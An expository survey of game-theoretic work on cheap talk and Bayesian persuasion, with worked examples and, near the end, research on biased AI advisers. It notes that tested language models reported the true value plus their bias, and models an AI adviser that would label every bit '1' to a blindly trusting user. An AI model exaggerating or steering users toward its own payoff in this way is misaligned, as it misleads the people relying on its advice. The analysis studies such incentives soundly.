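Cheap talk can convey nothing even when the two agents want exactly the same thing. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, retell an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns in a church tower to tell Paul Revere whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. If Revere never looks at the tower, the sexton may as well hang lanterns at random, and if the lanterns are random, Revere may as well not look.

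### The recommendation letters without commitment

For Revere and the sexton, babbling is one possibility among several. For the professor and the recruiter, nothing better is possible.

Suppose that some letter gives a student a chance of being hired. The professor earns a point for any hire, so every student, strong or weak, gets one of the letters with the highest chance of leading to a hire. Since a third of all students are strong, there must be at least one of these letters for which the probability that the student is strong is 1/3 or less. Hiring on that letter would lose the recruiter at least 1/3 of a point on average, so the recruiter would never do it. That letter then has no chance of leading to a hire, which contradicts the assumption. In every equilibrium, therefore, nobody is hired and both agents get 0.

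The policy of recommending a quarter of the weak students was worth 1/2 to the professor and 1/6 to the recruiter. It worked only because the professor was bound to it. A professor who is free to choose gains a point for each additional weak student they recommend.

### When interests partly agree

The professor wants a hire in every state. Many advisers want different actions in different states, but their preferred action always differs from the receiver's in the same direction. For example, a marketplace may want its sellers to raise prices when demand is higher, but to set them somewhat higher than is best for the sellers.

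Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this situation in 1982. In its simplest version, the state s is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (a − s)², so its best action is s. The sender loses (a − s − b)², so it wants the action s + b, where b is its bias.

Full revelation is not an equilibrium for any b above 0. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would announce s + b. A receiver that expected this would subtract b, and the sender would then do better to announce s + 2b. The language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues announced the true value plus b, so they were not playing an equilibrium strategy.

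Rough statements can be credible even when exact ones would not be. If the sender can say only "low" or "high", exaggerating moves the receiver's action by a large step, which in many states would overshoot what the sender wants.

To see how rough the statements must be, suppose the messages in an equilibrium lead to several different actions. In state s, the sender picks a message that leads to the action closest to s + b, so the states that lead to the same action form an interval. Since all states are equally likely, the receiver's best action for an interval is its midpoint.

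Now take a state t on the boundary between two neighbouring intervals with lengths L and L′. The lower action is t − L/2 and the higher one is t + L′/2. In state t the sender must be indifferent between them, so the action it wants lies halfway between the two:

t + b = t + (L′ − L)/4

This gives L′ = L + 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the lengths have to add up to 1, so the first has length

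L₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

This must be positive, so the largest possible number of intervals N is −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Longest interval | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
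| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

Even a disagreement of one hundredth of the scale leaves the sender with only seven usable messages, and the top one covers more than a quarter of all states. The sender is most precise about low states because it does not want to make the state look lower than it is. When the disagreement, b, is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

### A bias of 0.12

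With b = 0.12, there can be two intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. The receiver chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". In the boundary state, 0.26, the sender wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions.

Within an interval of length L, the receiver's average loss is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. The total is

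(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 ≈ 0.035,

compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, under babbling. Two words from a biased adviser remove more than half of the receiver's loss.

The sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b². The sender's loss, ((a − s) − b)², expands to (a − s)² − 2b(a − s) + b². The average of the first term is the receiver's average loss. The second term averages to zero because the receiver's action is always the average state given the message, and the third is constant. Here the sender's average loss is 0.0352 + 0.0144 = 0.0496.

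This holds for every policy, as long as the receiver responds optimally. Averaged over all states, the sender and receiver therefore rank policies the same way, with full revelation first. If the sender could commit to honesty, its expected loss would be only 0.0144. Not being believed hurts the sender, but once it has seen the state, it would exaggerate to any receiver that believed it. The same is true at b = 0.3, where both agents would gain from honest reports but no information gets through.

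The receiver would also do better by letting the sender choose the action. The sender would choose s + 0.12, and the receiver would lose 0.0144 every time instead of 0.0352 on average. But this works only if the receiver cannot overrule the sender. If it could, it would subtract the 0.12 after hearing what the sender wants, and the sender would again have a reason to exaggerate.

In state 0.30, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.42. It says "high" because that leads the receiver to choose 0.63, which is closer to 0.42 than the 0.13 that "low" would lead to. The receiver would have done better with "low". The same happens in every state between 0.26 and 0.38. Blume and colleagues cite a definition by Sobel under which a sender deceives if another of its messages would have led the receiver to a better action. By that definition, the sender deceives 12 per cent of the time, even though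 the receiver knows the sender's policy and gains from listening.

### When an unreliable channel carries more

The results so far assume that the sender sends one message and that it always arrives. Blume and colleagues describe a game in which losing some messages helps both agents. The game has two equally likely states, and the table gives the sender's payoff first, then the receiver's.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Safe action |
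|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

With a reliable channel, the receiver always takes the safe action, and both sender and receiver get 2. If some message revealed state 1, its absence would reveal state 2, and the receiver would then take action 2. A sender in state 2 would get −1 from that, so it would rather send the message for state 1 and get 1.

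Now suppose the sender's only message is a carrier pigeon, which gets lost half the time. The sender releases it only in state 1. If it arrives, the receiver takes action 1. If it doesn't arrive, the probability of state 2 is 2/3, and the safe action is still as good for the receiver as any other. In state 1, the sender earns 2.5 on average by releasing the pigeon and 2 by keeping it. In state 2, the sender earns 2 by keeping it and 1.5 on average by releasing it. Both agents' average payoffs rise to 2.25 because the receiver can no longer be certain of state 2 when no pigeon arrives.

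In the Crawford-Sobel game, for any b between 0 and 1/4, a channel that sometimes replaces the message with a random one can do as well as the best neutral mediator.

### When interests are fully opposed

Suppose that whatever one agent gains, the other loses. A coin is hidden at random under one of two cups, and the sender knows which. The receiver keeps the coin if it picks the correct cup, and otherwise the sender keeps it. If a message made the receiver more likely to pick the left cup, the sender would send it when the coin was under the right cup.

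In general, if V is the payoff the receiver expects from acting on the prior, the receiver gets at least V in equilibrium, because it could ignore the messages. If the sender ignored the state and sent messages at random, the receiver's actions would be unrelated to the state, and it would get at most V. The sender gains whatever the receiver loses, so it would switch to random messages if the receiver were getting more than V. The receiver therefore gets exactly V, which means the action that was best on the prior is still a best choice after every message.

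So an adviser that is known to be an enemy is useless but harmless to a receiver that reasons well.

### Senders whose aim never changes

Salespeople, lobbyists and lawyers often want the same thing whatever the facts are. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that cheap talk from such a sender can still be informative if the sender has more than one outcome to hope for.

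In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither. The lawmaker passes a reform only if it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good, and at exactly 3/4 is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. This would hold if a good reform were worth +1 to the lawmaker and a bad one −3.

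Honest advice is not an equilibrium, because a think tank that was always believed would always recommend reform 2. But suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever that is the good one, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is. After a recommendation of reform 2, the lawmaker believes reform 2 is the good one with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. At that belief the lawmaker is indifferent about passing reform 2 and does so half the time, which gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. The think tank recommends reform 1 only when it is the good one, so the lawmaker always follows that recommendation, and the think tank's payoff is again 1. Because both messages give it the same payoff, the think tank has no reason to abandon the policy.

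Advice raises the think tank's payoff from 0 to 1, because without it the lawmaker would do nothing. With the payoffs of +1 and −3, the lawmaker gains 1/3 on average, all from the recommendations of reform 1.

Lipnowski and Ravid explain that the think tank gains credibility by making its self-serving message less informative. They prove that a sender of this kind can reach a given payoff above its no-advice payoff if and only if some policy guarantees it at least that payoff after every message. Honest reports guarantee the think tank at least 1. The professor has no such policy, since every policy includes some letter after which the recruiter won't hire.

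The think-tank equilibrium looks fragile. If the lawmaker passed reform 2 slightly more than half the time, the think tank would always recommend it. The equilibrium also requires the think tank to lie exactly a third of the time, even though it would do equally well lying more or less often if the lawmaker's response stayed the same.

Comparisons between products are more reliable. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, show that an expert whose motives are known can credibly compare different aspects of a situation. Take a seller with two products who earns the same from selling either. Suppose the value of each product to the buyer, and the value of going elsewhere, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Without advice, a product is worth 1/2 on average, and the buyer makes a purchase half the time. If the seller names the better product, its average value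 is 2/3, and the buyer makes a purchase two thirds of the time. The buyer would be just as likely to purchase if the seller named the worse one, so the seller gains nothing by lying. If one product paid a higher commission, the seller could gain by lying and would be in the think tank's position.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Cheap-talk theory doesn't predict very much, because it always permits babbling and often several other outcomes. With b = 0.01, there are equilibria with any number of intervals from one to seven. Crawford and Sobel favoured the one with the most intervals because both agents prefer it on average. But the sender speaks after seeing the state, and may then prefer a different one. For example, with b = 0.12 and a state of 0.38, the sender wants an action of 0.5, which is exactly what babbling would give it.

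Game theorists often rule out equilibria by asking what a receiver should conclude from an unexpected message. This method fails for cheap talk because a babbling sender can choose at random among all the available messages, so none is unexpected.

Joseph Farrell proposed instead that people who share a language can always say something new. If a sender says "the state is in this set", the receiver should believe it when the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those whose state is in the set. Blume and colleagues point out that this test is too strict for the Crawford-Sobel game, where it rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists. In the two-interval equilibrium with b = 0.12, for example, the sender could say "the state is above 0.593". If the receiver believed this, it would choose about 0.797 instead of 0.63, and the sender would prefer that only in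 states above 0.593. The statement is therefore credible, so the test rejects the equilibrium, even though no three-interval equilibrium exists to replace it.

A milder test, from Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Sobel, rejects an equilibrium if a sender in the lowest state would rather prove the state. With b = 0.12, a sender in state 0 wants the action 0.12. Babbling gives it 0.5, and proving the state would give it 0, which is closer, so the test rejects babbling. The equilibrium with two intervals gives it 0.13, almost exactly what it wants, so that equilibrium passes. Under fairly general conditions, the test selects the most informative equilibrium. The test gives a reason to expect that outcome but doesn't explain how two agents would reach it.

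### People in the laboratory

Blume and colleagues' survey describes many experiments in which people played cheap-talk games for money. As the theory predicts, senders generally pass on less information as their interests diverge from the receivers'. But senders are more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than they would be in any equilibrium.

Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found that senders were more honest than theory predicts, even when their bias was so large that messages should have had no effect. Average payoffs still stayed close to the equilibrium level, although both sides would have earned more if receivers had interpreted the messages correctly. In an experiment by Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz, sellers who knew the quality of an asset could describe it freely to buyers. Buyers often believed sellers who overstated the quality, and bid more than the asset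 was worth. More trades took place than without messages, mainly because buyers overpaid.

One explanation is that people reason less than equilibrium requires. Cai and Wang start from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. A slightly more sophisticated sender exaggerates to that receiver, a more sophisticated receiver discounts the exaggeration, and so on. They could classify three quarters of their subjects this way, with most senders one or two steps above plain honesty. This explains why senders are more truthful and receivers more trusting than in equilibrium, without assuming that people dislike lying, though some may. In a later experiment, Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer found that senders' pupils widened more for bigger deceptions, which could reflect guilt or just mental effort.

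Another reply is that players learn. With practice, behaviour moves towards equilibrium in some experiments but not in others. Andreas Blume and three colleagues ran a game with a reliable channel and incentives like those in the pigeon example. After 35 rounds of practice, senders in the equivalent of state 1 were still getting their favourite action every time, which no equilibrium allows. Other senders often imitated them, but not often enough to destroy the receivers' trust.

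Receivers can also give messages too little weight. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) cites work in which they did so out of caution or general distrust. The equilibrium is therefore a poor forecast of how much people will believe, and is more useful as a standard for how much they should believe if the sender is as strategic as the model assumes.

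### Simple learning programs

Programs that learn by trial and error start with no shared language and no tendency to be honest. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two of them play the Crawford-Sobel game with six possible states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The sender kept a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state, and the receiver did the same for each action after each message. Both mostly chose the option with the highest estimated payoff, and experimented less over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

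The programs nearly always ended up in or very close to an equilibrium, usually an informative one. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, where this version of the game allows only babbling, they babbled. They did less well at low bias. With states 0.2 apart, full revelation is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, because claiming the next state up would overshoot the adviser's target, but the programs revealed everything only when the bias was almost zero. Longer experimentation brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

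The theory therefore describes these simple programs better than it describes people. A troubling exception arose when low states were more likely than high ones. The receiver then ended up with less than babbling would have given it, and the sender with more. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that ties between the receiver's best actions are involved. Ties can't fully explain the result, because a receiver that takes any best action after each message does at least as well as one that ignores every message. These receivers seem to have settled on responses that were not the best available.

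The result also depends on how fast the receiver learns. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) pairs a learning sender with a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally. When the two share a goal, uninformative babbling does not last. If the sender uses one message slightly more often in some state, the receiver's response to that message moves slightly towards that state. The message then brings the sender a higher reward in that state, so the sender uses it there more often. In simulations with 21 states, the pair always obtained at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication.

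They never obtained all of it, even when the sender started with full revelation. Because any message might be one of the sender's experiments, the receiver responds cautiously, with an action closer to the middle. The sender then learns to exaggerate to correct for this, and ends up using the same message for several extreme states. Reducing the experimentation very slowly nearly always fixed the problem.

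Calvano and colleagues prove that this sender never settles into an equilibrium if it is biased. In their simulations, it used one or a few fixed messages for the highest states. In each lower state, it kept learning to imitate the state above, until the lowest state's message was free for a new use and the cycle began again. At any given moment, the messages still nearly revealed the lower states, and both agents did better than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

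That gain depends on a receiver that relearns the code as fast as it changes. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts, and a host who sees one suggestion a day may not keep up. They expect that a receiver that learns more slowly than the sender would get less information, and that communication might collapse into babbling.

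## Persuasion: advisers that commit in advance to a rule for their messages

As the letter example showed, a sender can do better by binding itself to a policy before it sees the state. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out the best policy for such a sender when the receiver knows the policy and reasons correctly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction and 0 for any acquittal. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, and the law requires a full report of the results. The investigation is therefore the signalling policy, and the prosecutor commits to it by choosing it before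 knowing its results.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The best investigation for the prosecutor always incriminates a guilty defendant, and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The probability of an incriminating result is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the probability of guilt after one is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

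At 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. Without that assumption, the prosecutor would aim slightly above 0.5 and lose almost nothing.

This kind of persuasion does not require false statements. Kamenica describes a model by Edward Lazear in which police patrol a road and drivers choose, mile by mile, whether to speed. Suppose 30 officers can each cover one mile of a 100-mile road, and drivers obey the limit wherever the chance of meeting an officer is at least 1/2. If the officers spread out at random over the whole road, drivers speed everywhere. If they always patrol the same 30 miles, drivers obey on those 30. But if the police announce a 60-mile stretch and patrol a random half of it each day, drivers obey on all 60.

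### The concave envelope

The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60 per cent of cases because the judge's posteriors must average to her prior. If some results make her more suspicious, others must make her less so. Here her posterior is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to her prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction. Any set of posteriors with the right average comes from some policy, and rearranging Bayes' rule gives the policy:

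P(m | s) = P(s | m) × P(m) / P(s)

For an innocent defendant and an incriminating result, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

A committed sender can therefore choose among sets of beliefs instead of among policies. Let μ be the judge's probability of guilt, and let w(μ) be the prosecutor's expected payoff when the judge acts on that belief. The payoff w(μ) is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If a policy leads to two possible beliefs, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph of w. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

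In general, the best the sender can achieve is the value at the prior of w's concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below w. In the prosecutor's case, the envelope rises as 2μ until μ = 0.5 and then stays at 1. The sender gains from messages at exactly those priors where the envelope is higher than w, which here are those strictly between 0 and 0.5.

Kamenica traces the method to work that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the American arsenal to the Soviets. For half a century the method stayed mostly within the theory of repeated games.

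The judge's two posteriors are typical of such policies. When she acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent. If she ever acquitted a guilty defendant, the prosecutor could design the investigation to return an incriminating result for that defendant instead, which would add a conviction and make the result more convincing. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because otherwise the prosecutor could get a few more innocent defendants convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow expect a car dealer to behave similarly, by frankly telling some customers that the car is not for them. The credibility this earns makes the remaining customers only just willing to buy.

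### Recommendations and obedience

The graph is impossible to draw when there are more than a few states, but the problem can also be written as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve well.

The first step is to replace messages with recommended actions. If an action is best for the receiver after each of two messages, it is still best when the receiver learns only that one of the two was sent. The sender can therefore merge all messages that lead to the same action, and one message per action is enough. Write r(a | s) for the probability of recommending action a in state s. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, state the sender's problem as choosing these probabilities to maximise

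Σ P(s) × r(a | s) × v(a, s), summed over all states and actions,

such that for every recommended action a and every alternative a′

Σ P(s) × r(a | s) × (u(a, s) − u(a′, s)) ≥ 0, summed over all states.

The second line is the obedience constraint. It requires that following a recommendation is the receiver's best choice, given what the recommendation reveals.

In the letter example, suppose the professor recommends a share p of the strong students and a share q of the weak ones. A third of the students are strong, so the professor gets (p + 2q)/3 per student if the recruiter obeys. Obeying "hire" is worth p/3 − 2q/3 to the recruiter, who obeys only if this is not negative, so q can be at most p/2. The constraint for "don't hire" then also holds, because students without a letter are weaker on average than the whole group. The professor's payoff rises in both p and q, so the best policy is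 to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones (p = 1, q = 1/2).

Of twelve students, four strong and four weak ones get letters, and the recruiter hires all eight. The professor therefore gets 2/3 per student and the recruiter gets 0. Lin and colleagues set q just below 1/2 so that the recruiter strictly prefers to hire. The bandit learners that Sreenivas and Larson trained on this game often settled on a q of 0.45.

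Sreenivas and Larson also give the solution for any share p₀ of strong students up to one half. The professor recommends a fraction p₀/(1 − p₀) of the weak students, and a share 2p₀ of all students is hired. If only one student in ten is strong, the professor can recommend only one weak student in nine, and a fifth of all students are hired. A committed professor can at most double the number of hires that honest letters would produce.

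The programme needs a variable for every pair of state and action, and the number of pairs can be very large. An adviser choosing among n stocks, each one of three types, faces 3ⁿ states. Dughmi and Xu find a fast way to compute the best policy when the stocks are independent and all have the same odds. When the odds differ between stocks, computing the adviser's best payoff exactly is as hard as a class of counting problems for which no fast method is known. Exactness may not matter much, though, because when the odds are the same and no payoff is negative, a simple policy that labels each stock "high" or "low" without looking at the others gets at least 63 per cent of the best possible payoff.

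### Why the recruiter gains nothing

The recruiter gets 0 from the best policy and would also get 0 without letters. The judge is right in 70 per cent of cases, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

The receiver expects to gain nothing from the sender's messages whenever it has two actions and no other information, and the sender always prefers the action that the receiver would not take on its own. When the sender recommends the receiver's default action, the receiver does what it would have done anyway. When the sender recommends the other action, it does so in so many cases where the default would be better that the receiver is indifferent between the two, and would expect to do equally well by ignoring the message.

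The receiver does not lose from the adviser's commitment, since it knows the policy and can ignore the messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion in the real world systematically harms the people it targets, those people are probably not fully rational. The recruiter does not gain from the professor's commitment either, even though the letters now carry real information and the recruiter hires two thirds of the students.

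### What would leave the recruiter a gain

Having more actions to choose from can help the recruiter. Suppose the recruiter can also offer a paid trial, which is worth +0.6 with a strong student and −0.4 with a weak one. The professor gets half a point for a trial. If the recruiter believes a student is strong with probability 1/2, hiring is worth 0 and a trial is worth 0.1, so under the old policy the recruiter would now offer trials instead of jobs. Hiring is at least as good as a trial only if the student is strong with probability 0.6 or more. To reach that, the professor has to cut the share of weak students who get letters from a half to a third. The option of a trial therefore lowers the professor's payoff to 5/9 and raises the recruiter's to 1/9, even though the recruiter never uses it.

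The recruiter's own information can have the same effect. Suppose the recruiter interviews every student, and the professor can't see the results. Two thirds of strong students do well in the interview, and so do one third of weak students. On its own, the interview doesn't help the recruiter, because even a student who does well is only 50 per cent likely to be strong. But the professor now wants letters strong enough that the recruiter will hire a student even after a bad interview. The professor's best policy is to recommend a quarter of the weak students. The recruiter then hires everyone with a letter and gets 1/6, and the professor gets 1/2.

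A more accurate interview can leave the recruiter worse off. If three quarters of strong students and one quarter of weak ones do well, the recruiter can earn 1/12 from the interview alone. The professor then no longer tries to get every student hired despite a bad interview. Three eighths of the strong students and one sixteenth of the weak ones get a glowing letter, which gets them hired however the interview goes. Everyone else gets a lukewarm letter, which gets them hired only if the interview goes well. The professor gets 23/48, slightly less than before, and the recruiter gets 1/12 in total, half as much as with the less accurate interview. Kamenica cites a result by Matyskova that letting the receiver pay to investigate after reading the message never helps the sender, but can help or harm the receiver.

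Restricting the receiver's actions can also help it. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) considers a setting with two states and two actions, in which the receiver wants to match its action to the state and the sender wants to steer the receiver's choice. In this setting, tighter constraints on the receiver's actions never leave it worse off. A choice of advisers would help much more. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) give conditions under which a receiver choosing among several committed senders keeps the whole gain from their information.

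Sometimes the sender simply has nothing more to gain. In an example from Dughmi and Xu, an investor picks one of two stocks and cares only about short-term returns. The adviser cares about long-term returns. Each stock is equally likely to be one of three types:

| Type | Short-term return | Long-term return |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.1 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 0 |

If the adviser reveals everything, the investor buys a high stock whenever there is one, and the long-term return averages 1/3. Saying nothing also gives 1/3. The adviser's best policy is to recommend the middle stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. This raises the long-term average to 5/9. The investor follows the advice because the recommended stock has an expected short-term return of 1.056, compared with 1.011 for the other. Picking without advice would give 1.033, so the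 advice adds about 0.02 to the investor's expected short-term return. Full information would add 0.44.

### The curvature rule

If w is convex, a straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph, so pushing the receiver's beliefs further apart never hurts the sender, and full revelation is best. If w is concave, such a line never lies above the graph, and silence is best. The professor's w is flat, then jumps, then is flat again, so it is neither convex nor concave, and the best policy is between full revelation and silence.

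Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the rule to a lobbyist who funds a study for a politician. The politician chooses a policy a and loses (a − s)², where s is the policy that is best for the public. The lobbyist wants a to be close to αs + (1 − α)t, where t is a target more extreme than any s, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the lobbyist cares about the facts. A rational politician chooses the average value of s given the study, so the lobbyist's average payoff is a constant plus (2α − 1) times the average of a². More informative studies spread out the politician's choices, which raises the average of a². The lobbyist should therefore reveal everything if α is above 1/2 and fund no study if α is below 1/2.

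The target t does not affect the lobbyist's decision. A lobbyist with α = 0 wants the same extreme policy whatever the facts are, but no study can change the politician's average choice, which always equals the average of s. A study would only make the policy less predictable, and a lobbyist with squared losses dislikes that. In this model, nobody would fund a slanted study. Industries do seem to fund them, and Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be unable to commit to reporting the results faithfully, or their payoffs may differ from those in the model.

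### A constant bias makes a committed sender honest

In the Crawford-Sobel game, a sender with bias b loses b² more than the receiver on average, so its expected payoff is

w = −(variance of the state under the receiver's belief) − b².

Merging two beliefs gives a variance at least as large as the average of their separate variances, because the merged belief also includes the gap between their means. So w is convex, and the committed sender reveals everything, whatever the size of b. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015), in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, prove that this is the only outcome under commitment, however likely the different states are. With b = 0.3, where cheap talk conveys nothing, commitment lowers the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0 and the sender's from 0.173 to 0.09.

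*On the Price of Transparency* (Li and Zhu, 2023) compares the sender's payoff in this game with and without commitment. As the bias b shrinks, the absolute gain from commitment shrinks but the relative gain grows, because the sender's loss is b² with commitment and roughly proportional to b without it. The sender's loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium is about 3.4 times its loss under commitment at b = 0.12, about 34 times at b = 0.01, and about 330 times at b = 0.001.

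Li and Zhu also show that commitment never lowers the sender's payoff in such games, because the sender could always commit to the policy it would have used in a cheap-talk equilibrium. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, as with the coin under the cups, commitment makes no difference.

Commitment therefore leads to honesty in the Crawford-Sobel game and to profitable distortion in the letter game. In both, the sender cannot change the receiver's average belief. In the Crawford-Sobel game, the receiver's action moves in step with the belief, so the average action is fixed too, and vagueness only adds errors that both agents dislike. In the letter game, the recruiter's action changes abruptly. A student who is 50 per cent likely to be strong gets the same job as one who is certain to be, so the professor can recommend some weak students along with the strong ones and still get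 them hired.

For the same reason, bringing the two agents' interests closer together can reduce the information that gets through. Suppose the recruiter loses only 1/4 of a point on a weak hire. This recruiter would hire everyone even without letters, which is what the professor wants, so the professor does best by giving no useful information. A recruiter who loses three points on a weak hire will hire a student only if the probability that the student is strong is at least 3/4, so the professor can recommend only one weak student in six. These letters are much more informative, but the recruiter still does no better than without them.

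### A ceiling on the help from a biased adviser

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a person can still learn from an AI system that has committed to the policy that suits it best. The state is a string of n bits, and the AI system sees all of it. The person guesses every bit and gets a point for each correct guess. The system gets a point for each guess of 1, correct or not. With a single bit, this is the game between the prosecutor and the judge.

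Let pᵢ be the prior probability that bit i is 1. Without advice, the person guesses the likelier value of each bit and expects to get R₀ bits right, where R₀ is the sum of the larger of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any policy that is optimal for the sender, the person gets at most

(n + R₀)/2

bits right on average. In terms of mistakes, the person expects n − R₀ of them without advice, and the sender's favourite policy removes at most half. Since R₀ is at least n/2, the person's score is at most 3/2 of what it would be without advice. Full honesty could double it.

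Their proof, slightly shortened, has three steps. Let R be the average number of correct guesses, S the average number of guesses of 1, and P the average number of 1s in the string.

1. For any bit x and guess a, the point for being correct plus the value of a is at most 1 + x. Checking the four cases confirms this. Adding up over the bits gives R + S ≤ n + P, so the person makes at least S − P mistakes.

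2. The sender always has a fairly good policy available. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the person both strings, without saying which is real. Each is real with probability 1/2, so the person is willing to guess 1 wherever at least one of the strings has a 1. For bit i this happens with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)² = 2pᵢ − pᵢ². The sender's optimal policy must do at least as well in total, so S is at least the sum of these numbers.

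3. Subtracting P, which is the sum of the pᵢ, leaves at least Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) mistakes. Each term is the smaller of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ times the larger one, and the larger one is at least 1/2. The total is therefore at least half of n − R₀.

If the bits are independent, the person gains nothing, because the sender can treat each bit as a separate letter game. It always says "1" for bits that are more likely to be 1, and for the others it adds just enough false 1s to leave the person indifferent between guessing 0 and 1. If the bits are nearly independent, the gain is small. When every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be with independent bits and the same pᵢ, the person gains at most ηn correct guesses, or at most five for a hundred bits and η = 0.05.

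Correlation between bits helps the person because a message about one bit also reveals information about others. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six bits and six possible strings. Without advice, the person gets 3.1 bits right. If the sender could treat the bits separately, it would get 5.8 guesses of 1, but with the correlations it gets only 5. The person gains the 0.8 that the sender loses, and gets 3.9 bits right. For example, to get the last two bits guessed as 1, the sender uses the same message for 100101 and 100110, so that each of those bits is 1 with probability 1/2. Both strings start with 1001, so the person learns the first four bits and gets five out of six right.

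The ratio in this example is 39/31, or about 1.26, so the largest possible ratio is between 1.26 and 1.5. Yachbes and Tardos leave the exact value open.

Despite the word "guarantees" in the title, the theorem limits how much the advice can help. It guarantees only that the person does no worse than R₀, which follows from the general result about free information. The limit also depends heavily on what the sender wants. An adviser with the constant bias from the Crawford-Sobel game would reveal everything, and no comparable limit would apply. Yachbes and Tardos list other restrictions: there is only one sender, it sees the entire state, and the person's payoff is the number of correct bits. That payoff may not fit a patient deciding on an operation, who may need to get several facts right at once or may care about one far more than the rest.

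The person in the model also knows the prior and the sender's policy. In the six-bit example, if the user trusted the system blindly, the system would announce 1 for every bit, and the user would get 2.9 bits right instead of 3.1.

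## Whether an AI adviser can be held to a rule for its messages

In the Crawford-Sobel game with a bias of 0.3, a sender reveals everything if it is committed to a rule for its messages and nothing if it isn't. So any forecast of how much an AI adviser will reveal depends on whether the adviser counts as committed, and researchers disagree about that.

### Two models of the same adviser

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, treat AI advisers as committed to a rule for their messages. The senders are the companies that build the models. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, determine how it continues any conversation, so they amount to a signalling policy. The company chooses this policy before a user asks anything and fixes it by deploying a particular version. Collina and colleagues also assume that the user knows every adviser's policy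 and responds optimally.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues consider cheap talk the right model. Their sender is the language model itself, which writes its message after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that an outsider has verified. The receiver must therefore expect whatever message suits the sender given those facts.

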